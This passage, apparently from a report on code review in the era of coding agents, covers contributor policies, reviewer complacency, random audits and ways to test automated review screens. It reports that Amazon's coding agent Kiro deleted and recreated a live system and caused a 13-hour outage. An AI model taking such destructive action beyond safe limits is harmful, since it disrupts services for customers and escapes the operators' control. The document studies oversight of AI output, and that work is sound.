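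*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites evidence that occasional contributors now have more trouble getting their work accepted. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects and found that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18.18% lower than they estimate it would otherwise have been. This could mean that projects have become stricter, that the contributions have become worse, or both. The paper also cites research by Pinto and colleagues, who found that casual contributors to popular GitHub projects were 49% of all contributors but made only 1.7% of the commits, so losing them has little immediate effect on the amount of code. But a project that turns them away may find it harder to recruit its next maintainers.

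#### Rules on disclosure and accountability

Hora and Robbes, also cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found policies on AI-assisted contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% permitted such contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Some projects ban AI-generated contributions because of concerns about quality, accountability or where the code came from. Others allow AI but hold the contributor responsible for understanding, testing and maintaining the result.

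Requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI is easy, but disclosure alone doesn't show whether they understand the code. It may also give them a reason to hide their use of AI, since 13.4% of survey respondents said they now review AI-authored pull requests last. Requiring contributors to be able to explain their changes addresses the maintainer's problem more directly, and applies equally to code copied from a website.

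Most respondents preferred to give newcomers a way to get their changes reviewed. When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not return, 55.6% would ask the person to show that they understood the change before reviewing it, 38.1% would want them to discuss the issue first, and 29.7% would require the pull request to pass automated screening. Only 12.6% would close it if it looked like unmodified AI output. Projects' written policies are harsher. Hora and colleagues later studied 281 policies and found that closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure. The difference may arise because projects with written policies receive more unwanted submissions, or because people describe themselves as more patient in a survey than they are in practice.

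Respondents judged newcomers mainly by what they did during the review. A professional response to first feedback was rated highly influential by 82.4% of respondents, and evidence of testing by 81.2%, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. The paper argues that it is difficult to answer feedback well without understanding the change. This may soon stop being true, because a contributor can pass the maintainer's questions to an agent and paste back the answers. A request to reproduce the bug, or to show how the change behaves on a case the maintainer chooses, is harder to meet with fluent text alone.

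A project can limit the harm to good newcomers by treating a failed screen as a request for more information. The screening tool would reply with the name of the missing item, such as a test or a link to the issue, and reopen the pull request once the contributor supplies it. Contributors should also be able to dispute a finding, so that a false positive does not keep them out permanently.

### Sign-off rules after outages at Amazon

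In early 2026, the press reported that Amazon had added human checks after outages involving AI tools. Amazon confirms adding one of these checks but denies adding another.

The first outage occurred in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to the newsletter Last Week in AWS, Amazon's coding agent Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system, taking the Cost Explorer service offline in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that the outage lasted 13 hours, that the AI tools had a human operator's permissions, and that peer review was not mandatory.

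Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems). The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Financial Times claimed that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes to Amazon's retail website by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the newspaper's report of four severe incidents in one week in March, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one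 involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents that CNBC obtained suggest that Amazon did tighten its rules in some way. Roytburg reports that a senior vice president wrote in them that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day measure for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. The accounts are compatible if the friction applied to all changes to these systems, whether or not AI helped write them.

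None of these reports shows whether the new checks prevented any outages. In the December case, a second person might well have stopped the agent from deleting a live system, because the danger was visible in the command. A senior engineer's sign-off would have been less certain to help with the wiki error, because the engineer would have had to know that the advice was out of date. Sign-off also takes time from the engineers whose reviews are hardest to replace. The shop could follow the narrower approach in the documents by requiring a second person for changes to payments and prices, whoever wrote the code, and reviewing the rule after 90 days.

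## Keeping reviewers attentive when most changes are clean

Requiring a second person to approve changes to payments and prices helps only if that person still looks for faults. An automated screen can make reviewers less careful. They rarely find defects because the screen removes most of them before review, and they have less reason to check because it is usually right. Coding agents also give them more code to read.

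### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The researchers used the AI tools' logs to find when each developer started using AI. They then compared the change in that developer's monthly output with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Because developers started at different times, this method can separate the effect of AI from the effects of company-wide events, such as the announcement itself. However, developers chose when to start. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing with further use.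 By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. *Silent approvals*, which are human approvals with no written comment, stayed at about half.

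Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows roughly where the extra pull requests went. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026.

| Human review | Of 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Of 310 in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but about seven in eight of the additional pull requests got a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to be spreading a fixed amount of careful reading over more code, though they can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

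Pull requests that received review comments did not merge faster either. The slowest tenth of them took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before volume rose. The company's overall delays shrank because more pull requests merged without review comments.

### What stable merge and revert rates can hide

The company still merged most of its pull requests, though the rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Neither figure shows that quality held. If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate stays high because they let more faulty code through. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. Fast growth also lowers the revert rate a little, because this month's reverts undo work from an earlier month with fewer pull requests.

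Developers who use agents may also prefer to submit a fix instead of a revert. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

They checked quality most directly by looking at what developers did after merging an AI-written change. Within 14 days, developers opened more bug fixes than they did after other changes, but new features rose by about the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check leaves out fixes by colleagues and faults that took longer to appear. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

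The study also doesn't isolate the screen's effect on reviewers. The review figures are trends across one company and weren't part of the comparison between developers. AI review spread while the load per reviewer doubled and the share of pull requests written by agents rose to about 90%. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically. Reviewers may have commented less because they had too much to read, because they trusted the AI reviewer, or because its comments already covered their points. To separate these causes, the company would have had to introduce the AI reviewer in some teams before others.

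After the announcement, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. These differences count against the idea that people approved agents' code without careful review.

### Rare defects are easier to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

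The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 breast X-rays to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the added X-rays showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read showed it. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 X-rays in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in normal work. But the radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

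People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they need more convincing before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become much less willing to report targets when they are rare, but found no reliable change in their ability to recognise them. A code reviewer affected in this way might notice an odd line, assume there is a good reason for it, and approve the change. Other research suggests that people also stop searching sooner, or that their thoughts drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on tests of 60 people.

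The effect on code reviewers may be smaller than these figures suggest. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get such feedback, and in two experiments the paper describes, on road hazards and blood cells, rarity made no reliable difference when people got no feedback. Effects were also larger in smaller studies, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. And most of the experiments compared sets where about half of the images contained a target with sets where 2% to 5% did.

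The screen in the running example makes a smaller difference because it only reduces the share of defective changes from 10% to 3%. In the combined data, the shift in willingness grew by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how common targets were. The seven-point drop would therefore add about 0.4 standard deviations to the shift, compared with an average shift of 1.8 in the experiments.

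However, particular kinds of defect are much rarer than defects in general. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the 30 defects left after the screen belong to 15 different kinds, each kind appears in one change in 500. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

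### Reliable aids get less checking

People also check an automated aid less when it is usually right, which researchers call *complacency*. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, links it closely to automation bias because in both cases people pay too little attention to the aid's possible mistakes. Both tend to increase when people have a lot to do.

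*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often. But even then, they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand, so making a screen less reliable would not make reviewers as attentive as they would be without it. Very reliable systems give people almost no practice at catching failures. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

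*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people in medicine follow a decision aid most readily when it classes a case as normal. They are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. A reviewer with twenty pull requests left on a Friday afternoon, all with passing checks, is in a similar position.

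None of these experiments used code, and there seems to be no published experiment that varies how common defects are, or how reliable the screen is, and then counts what code reviewers miss. The closest evidence is indirect. Tufano and colleagues found that giving reviewers comments may narrow where they look, and Trębacz has said that people at OpenAI began to rely on its automated reviewer. Code review also differs from searching an image, because a reviewer has to work out what a program does, often over several minutes, and a defect has no fixed appearance. These differences could make reviewers less likely to decide quickly and automatically that nothing is wrong, but could also make it easier for them to stop early, because they can never be sure they have looked at everything that matters.

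### What escapes when attention falls

In the running example, the coding agent repairs the 70 defects that the screen catches, so reviewers see a serious defect once in 33 changes instead of once in ten. Suppose 20 reviewers share the 1,000 weekly changes. Without the screen, if they caught half of the defects, each would find two or three a week. With the screen, if seeing fewer defects lowered the share they catch to 30%, each would find about one every two weeks.

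Even so, only 21 defects would escape, compared with 50 without the screen. A weaker screen leaves less room for inattention. If it caught only 40 of the 100 defects, reviewers would have to catch at least 10 of the remaining 60 for no more than 50 to escape.

The total may not show a change in the kinds of defects that escape. Suppose 20 of the 100 defects are wrong business rules, such as letting customers combine a discount with the seasonal sale, and the screen never detects this kind. The 70 defects it catches then all come from the other 80.

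| Kind of defect | Present | Escape without the screen | Left after the screen | Escape after weaker human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong business rules | 20 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| All others | 80 | 40 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 30 | 21 |

With the screen, 33 fewer ordinary defects escape, but four more wrong business rules do. If a wrong business rule does as much harm as nine ordinary defects, the company is worse off with the screen. A team that counts only the total would not notice the problem, because the number of escaped defects has more than halved. The fall from 50% to 30% is an assumption, and attention may not fall equally for both kinds of defect.

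### Limiting what reviewers have to read

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on careful review as an inequality:

number of items × time each item needs ≤ reviewers' available time

If each of the 1,000 changes needs ten minutes of review, the team needs about 167 hours a week. Twenty reviewers with four hours each per week have only 80 hours. They can review 480 changes properly or spend less than five minutes on each of the 1,000.

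The best evidence that this matters comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The parallel with silent approvals is plausible, but the research did not involve code.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the volume keeps growing. Doubling the number of reviewers would absorb about eight months of growth at the rate He and colleagues found at the company they studied. A team could instead limit how many agent-written pull requests each developer may have waiting for review. This would give developers a reason to submit the changes they need most and to read them before submitting. Naito's argument for limiting intake is theoretical and concerns fields where anyone can submit work, so it fits open-source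 projects better than companies. Naito doesn't show that a limit would help reviewers find more defects.

Limiting the size of each change may help. The AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested missed fewer bugs in small changes, and people probably do too. But splitting changes does not reduce the total amount of code. If agents split the 1,000 changes into 3,000, the same 30 defects appear only once per 100 changes. It is unclear whether reviewers' attention depends on how many defects they find per change or per hour of reading.

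Reviewers could also read fewer changes in more depth. Suppose they catch 30% of the 30 remaining defects, or nine, when they skim all 1,000 changes. In the same time, they could read 300 changes carefully and catch half of the defects in them. A random 300 would contain about nine defects, of which reviewers would catch four or five. Careful reading catches more than skimming only if the chosen changes contain over 60% of the defects (30% ÷ 50%), or at least 19 of the 30. About one in 16 of the changes they read would then contain a defect, which research on rare targets suggests would help them stay alert. No experiment on code has compared the two approaches.

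### Planting defects

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection. It adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners straight away when they have spotted one. The system is mainly for training and monitoring screeners, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

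Students searched displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that this happened mainly because the added displays made Ts seem more common, not because of the feedback.

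Planting targets helped students find only targets like the planted ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students got no better at finding the other. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, four in five planted targets were the same letter. Students found 75.6% of the real targets with planting and 68.0% without it. They examined about as many items in both cases, but with planting they looked first at items that resembled the more frequently planted letter.

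In code review, then, planting simple errors, such as a loop that runs once too often, would probably teach reviewers to look for the kind of error the screen already catches. The team would have to plant wrong business rules instead, but these don't look alike, so practice on one may not help reviewers find the next.

Planting enough defects to make them seem more common is also a lot of work. To raise the share of defective changes from 3% back to 10%, the team would have to add 78 defective changes a week, which would take reviewers 13 hours to read at ten minutes each. The team would also need a reliable way to stop anyone from merging them.

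Other results from image searches are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier tests of seven remedies, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Planting defects therefore has the most experimental support of the remedies, but the evidence comes from searches of letters and X-rays, and there seems to be no trial of it in code review.

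### Changing what reviewers have to answer

Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over how they respond to rare targets. Forcing reviewers to take longer may not work either. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed in the laboratory, including a delay before people could respond and a display of the areas they had not yet looked at. A review tool that disables the approval button for five minutes, or lists the files a reviewer has not opened, could fail too.

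Changing the question had a stronger effect. The same paper describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the effect of rarity disappeared. But the effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked people whether the item they had picked was a target.

A review tool could prompt reviewers with the question "Which part of this change is most likely to be wrong, and how did you check it?" Reviewers can't answer by approving, so they have to look for something even in a clean change. They would still have to decide whether to merge it, and the laboratory results suggest that they could again approve despite their doubts. But code reviewers, unlike people looking at letters, can run the suspicious part to see what it does. The team could ask the question only for changes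 where a mistake would do serious harm, so that answering it doesn't become a routine that people hand to an agent.

Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people in laboratory searches found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, though rarity had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted. A company that counts only merged pull requests rewards reviewers for approving quickly, so a team could give them credit for finding a wrong business rule. None of this research tested code reviewers.

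### Keeping people for what the screen can't judge

The team could also stop asking people to repeat the screen's work. Suppose all 20 wrong business rules are in the 200 changes that alter prices, discounts, taxes or refunds, and the ten other defects that the screen missed are spread evenly across all 1,000 changes, so two of them are also in this group. If people review only these 200 changes, they meet a defect about once in nine changes, about as often as they did before the team had a screen. Suppose this brings the share of defects they catch back to 50%.

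| Arrangement | Changes people read | Wrong business rules that escape | Other defects that escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen, people read everything | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Screen, people read everything less attentively | 1,000 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Screen, people read only rule changes | 200 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Fewer defects escape in total, even though people read only a fifth of the changes. With 80 hours a week, the reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each change they read, which is enough time to try the feature and ask whoever set the rule what they intended.

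This arrangement has indirect support, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. People did better than AI reviewers on maintainability problems in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that people search better when there is more to find. Similar advice comes from He and colleagues, who recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, set targets for review depth as well as output, and track the code that people no longer read.

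As with other routing rules, the team should choose the 200 changes by what the code controls, but the choice doesn't have to be perfect. If a quarter of the wrong business rules were in the other 800 changes, 12 or 13 would escape, still fewer than the 14 that escape when people read everything less attentively.

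## Measuring whether defects still get through

The numbers of escaped defects in the running example are assumptions. A real team can't look up how many defects it missed, because a defect enters the records only after someone finds it. Most teams therefore track things that are easier to count, but each of these can improve while review gets worse.

### What the usual measures show

| Measure | What it shows | How it can look good while review worsens |
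|---|---|---|
| Comments acted on | People or agents use the findings | The screen reports only obvious problems, or an agent obeys wrong findings |
| Positive reactions | Those who react like the comments | People who have stopped reading don't react |
| Time to merge | Changes move quickly | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Reverts | Someone noticed a fault and undid the change | Developers submit fixes instead |
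| Follow-up fixes | Someone found a fault and repaired it | Nobody has found the faults yet |
| Incidents | A fault disrupted the service | Wrong prices don't take the shop offline |

The first three measures describe use and speed, and OpenHands' figures show how far these can diverge from quality. Wang and Smith define their reviewer's precision as the share of its suggestions that end up in the merged code. They count a pull request with no suggestions as perfect, so a reviewer that reported nothing would score 100%. If the reviewer comments on half of all pull requests and developers adopt 40% of its suggestions on each, its average precision across all pull requests is 70%.

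Their recall is the automated reviewer's share of the suggestions that developers adopted. If developers adopt ten suggestions from the reviewer and ten from people, recall is 50%. If people then pay less attention and developers adopt only five of their suggestions, recall rises to 67%, although the reviewer finds no more problems. People also comment after the reviewer 85% of the time, so problems that both would have found count as the reviewer's.

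Wang and Smith also report that static analysis finds fewer faults in their code than before, and that test coverage has risen by nearly 25%. This is better evidence because it concerns the code itself. But screening removes mostly the same faults that static analysis detects, so the improvement may not extend to incorrectly implemented business rules.

A review comment marked as resolved may not have led to a fix. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. Someone reformats the line, which makes the comment look out of date but doesn't change what the function does. After the next edit, the function rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third edit fixes the function fully, but a fourth, in a different part of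 the code, lets zero through again.

Alenezi built artificial revision histories for 441 such problems. A rule that treated a problem as resolved once the commented line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still there. Testing each problem only until it first passed caught none of the problems that came back. Repeating the tests whenever the code they depended on changed caught 80% to 88% of them. The programs were small and Alenezi designed the histories, so these percentages don't carry over to real projects. But a team on a real project that turns each serious finding into a permanent test will still notice if the problem returns.

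Reverts, follow-up fixes and incidents are evidence of real harm, but they appear late and miss some defects. If the shop changes its screen in June, many of July's incidents will come from code that it merged before the change. Adams and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several merge close together. They leave measuring the rate of escaped defects to future work, so RADAR's low revert and incident rates shouldn't be read as that rate. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer merged pull requests that later needed bug fixes, but they give no figure. At the company that doubled its output, reverts stayed flat, but bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall.

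### A random audit

An audit can find defects before they cause trouble. The shop could run one every month:

1. Write down what counts as a serious defect, such as charging a customer the wrong amount or exposing personal data.
2. Draw changes at random from all those the screen passed, including any that skipped human review.
3. Give each change to a developer who neither requested nor reviewed it. This auditor receives the task description, the codebase and the version that the screen passed, but not the screen's findings, the repair record or the reviewer's comments.
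4. Have the auditor run the code and try its riskiest cases, allowing about 40 minutes per change.
5. Ask another developer to confirm each serious defect, then check whether it was still there after the merge.

Any defects in the version that passed the screen are ones the screen missed. Those that remain after the merge are escaped defects, and the difference between the two counts shows how many defects ordinary review removed.

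The 3 ÷ *n* limit given earlier for Meta's runbooks also applies to audits. If 60 randomly chosen changes contain no serious defects, the upper limit on the defect rate is about 5%, because at that rate a random sample of 60 would include at least one defective change about 95% of the time. Finding one defect raises the limit to about 8%, and finding two raises it to about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 300 audits that find no serious defects, or 200 hours of work.

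These limits assume that auditors find every serious defect in the changes they audit. If they find only half, a clean audit of 60 changes puts the rate below about 10%, not 5%. In the running example, 3% of changes still contain a serious defect after the screen. Auditors who catch half of these would find none in 60 changes about 40% of the time, so one clean audit is weak evidence that few defects get through. A team can combine several months of results if the screen and the coding agent have not changed much over that time.

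#### Which changes to draw

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing whether AI researchers understand the work their agents produce. Checking screened code for defects involves the same sampling problem. If 5% of the work would fail, 45 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure, and 90 audits have a 99% chance. Auditors can find problems sooner by picking work that looks risky, but that sample can't show how common the problems are. The paper therefore recommends choosing some audits at random and not letting auditors skip them because the work looks harmless.

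The shop could also sample risky code more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 weekly changes alter business rules, and it audits 40 of those and 20 of the other 800. The auditors find four defective changes among the 40 and none among the 20. The overall estimate is not 4 in 60, or 6.7%, because rule changes make up two thirds of the sample but only a fifth of the code changes:

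estimated rate = 20% × (4 ÷ 40) + 80% × (0 ÷ 20) = 2%

The 20 clean audits are weak evidence about the other 800 changes, so the true figure could easily be higher.

Audits may also make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated aid more and showed less automation bias. To get this benefit, reviewers should know that audits happen but not which changes the team will pick.

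### Estimating what both reviews missed

An audit counts only the defects that the auditor finds. If the screen and a person review the same code independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose the screen finds 20 defects in a set of changes and a person finds 15, ten of which the screen also found. The person caught 10 of the screen's 20, so they seem to catch about half of all defects. Their 15 should then be half of the total:

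estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

| | Person found it | Person missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen found it | 10 | 10 |
| Screen missed it | 5 | 5 (estimated) |

Together they found 25 different defects, which leaves an estimated five that neither saw. The team has to record which defects both found, because the estimate can't be calculated from the totals of 20 and 15 alone. Because the counts are small, chance alone could put the number of unseen defects anywhere from zero to about 11, by a standard approximation. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) also prefer a range to a single number in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*.

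The estimate is unreliable if the person has seen the screen's findings. Suppose they confirm all 20 and add the same five of their own. The formula gives 20 × 25 ÷ 20 = 25, which implies that no defects remain, although five do. If the list narrows their attention and they add only two, the formula gives 22 and again implies that none remain, although eight of the 30 do. The estimated total falls when the person searches less.

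A repair loop causes the opposite problem. The agent has already fixed the defects that the screen found, so a person who reads the repaired version can't find them again. The overlap is then zero, and the formula gives no estimate. The person has to review the agent's original submission instead, so the team needs to save it.

Even independent reviews tend to give an estimate that is too low, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 defects, 20 easy to find and 20 hard. The screen catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and the person catches 60% and 15%. The screen then finds 20 defects and the person finds 15, including about ten that the screen also found. These are the same counts as before, but about 15 defects remain unseen instead of five.

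Research on software inspections found this bias in practice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute it to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method is accurate enough and the underestimate is substantial. The inspectors were people, and a screen and a person may differ more in what they miss than two people do. Still, a team with one screen and one auditor should treat the result as a probable minimum, so even an estimate of zero unseen defects is not a reason to stop looking.

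### Testing a change to the screen

A team that changes its screen and compares the months before and after can't tell what caused any difference. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that when Meta loosened RADAR's threshold, it may also have been adding new sources of code changes, updating models or altering the validation rules. Three other methods test a change to the screen more fairly.

#### Random assignment

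The team can randomly assign each pull request to the new or old version of the screen, so that the two groups are similar on average in size, difficulty and author. This works well for a new check inside the repair loop, but less well for anything that affects reviewers' habits. Someone who has learned to rely on the new AI reviewer will not start reading carefully again when the next pull request is in the other group. To measure such effects, the team should randomly assign individual reviewers or whole teams of reviewers, and analyse the results by reviewer or team, since one person's reviews tend to resemble each other.

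A team testing a new version of a screen should decide beforehand which results would count against it. Meta's trials of automated fixes had goal measures, such as the share of usable review comments that led to a fix the author applied. They also had what *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* calls safety measures: how long a change spent in review, how long reviewers looked at it, and how long it took from publication to closure. A trial of a screen also needs a count of serious defects, preferably from auditors who don't know which version screened each change.

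Such a trial would need about 3,800 audited changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of serious defects from 3% to 2%, even if the auditors made no mistakes. Few teams can audit that many. A smaller trial can still show whether reviewers comment less or spend less time on each change, and a test set of known bugs can show whether the screen itself finds more of them.

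#### Staggered rollout

If everyone will eventually get the new version, the team can introduce it in a few groups at a time and compare them with the groups still waiting, since a busy season or a new coding agent will affect both. The order should be random, because if the keenest groups go first, their enthusiasm may explain the result. The comparison ends once the last group has switched, so the intervals between switches have to be long enough for defects to show up.

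#### Running the new version silently

A team can test a new threshold alongside the old one without letting it affect any decisions. Suppose the team lets the safest 20% of changes skip human review and is considering raising that to 50%. For four weeks, it keeps the old rule but records what the new one would have done. Of the 4,000 changes in those weeks, 1,200 fall between the two thresholds, and people still review them all. If reviewers find six serious defects in these changes, the new rule would have merged at least six. If reviewers catch only half of the serious defects, the total would be about 12, or one for every 100 changes that would newly skip review.

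A silent run puts no customers at risk, and the team needs to examine only the changes on which the two rules disagree. But the team can't learn from it how people would behave once the new rule took effect. Developers might split their work into smaller changes to get below the threshold, or reviewers might read the remaining changes more carefully because there are fewer of them. Silent runs are therefore best for testing thresholds and new checks, and can't be used to evaluate a new way of displaying findings.

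### What to log and when to suspend automatic approval

All of these methods depend on records that the team can't reconstruct later. For each change, it should save:

- the agent's first version, the version that the screen passed and the merged version
- the models, instructions and thresholds in use at the time, for both the coding agent and the screen
- every finding, and whether someone fixed, rejected or ignored it
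- the risk score, the route and the reviewer
- any later fix, revert or incident that the team traces back to the change

When someone finds a serious defect, these records show where the process failed. The screen may have missed the defect, someone may have dismissed a correct finding, or a later edit may have brought back a problem that the agent had fixed. Each failure calls for a different remedy. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for regular reviews of this kind, which would track, by severity, how many defects occur and how long they take to discover. Both groups acknowledge that such figures lag behind events.

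They also point out that a measure is hard to act on if nobody has decided which value is too high. The shop should therefore set its rule for suspending automatic approval before it sees any results. It might suspend approval for a type of change, and send those changes to people, whenever:

- an audit confirms a serious defect in a change that skipped review
- such a change causes an incident
- the model or the instructions behind the screen change, until the screen passes a new test
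- the month's audits have not taken place

Bodkin and colleagues propose a rule similar to the last condition. If an audit can't take place in time, the work is put on hold as if it had failed. Without such a rule, audits are likely to lapse when reviewers have the least time.

Suspending one type of change is usually enough. Meta, for example, can pause RADAR for a single use that has caused an incident and keep it running for the others. A pause does not prove that the type is unsafe, because 300 audits would find at least one defect 78% of the time even if only one change in 200 were defective. During the pause, the team can find the cause, check similar changes and decide whether the defect rate is still acceptable.

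### Retesting with the team's own bugs

A model update can make a screen better on average but worse at something the team depends on. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that some did better overall but missed bugs the other model had caught, with losses of up to 8.9%. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with losses of at most 1.2%. An update can also change the cost. When the researchers ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it started an average of nine helper agents per review, compared with 0.1 for Opus 4.8, and the cost rose sharply. They advise teams to retest periodically and revise their instructions, since instructions that helped one model may do little for the next.

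The 40 past bugs the shop used to choose its checks can start a permanent test set. The set should include both bugs that reviewers caught before merging and bugs that escaped, scored separately because the escaped ones are closer to what the screen has to find now. Somebody should check by hand that each change blamed for a bug introduced it and that a reviewer could have spotted it. The set also needs changes with no known defect, or a screen that flags everything would get a perfect score.

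A screen that finds 25 of the 40 bugs has a measured recall of 62.5%, but with so few bugs, its true recall on similar ones could be anywhere from 47% to 76%. It helps to compare two versions bug by bug. Suppose an updated screen finds 28, catching six bugs the old version missed but missing three it caught. Chance could easily produce that difference, especially since AI reviewers' results vary from run to run, so the shop should run each version several times. If the updated version misses the same three bugs every time and all three concern payments, the shop has a good reason to keep the old version for payment code or add a test for that kind of error.

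The test set loses its value if the team tunes the screen to it. If the reviewer misses a bug and a developer then adds "check that discount codes work only once" to its instructions, the reviewer will score better on that bug without getting better at finding others. The shop can hide half of the bugs from whoever writes the instructions.

Old bugs become less representative as agents write more of the code. The team can keep the set current by adding each serious defect that an audit finds or a customer reports.
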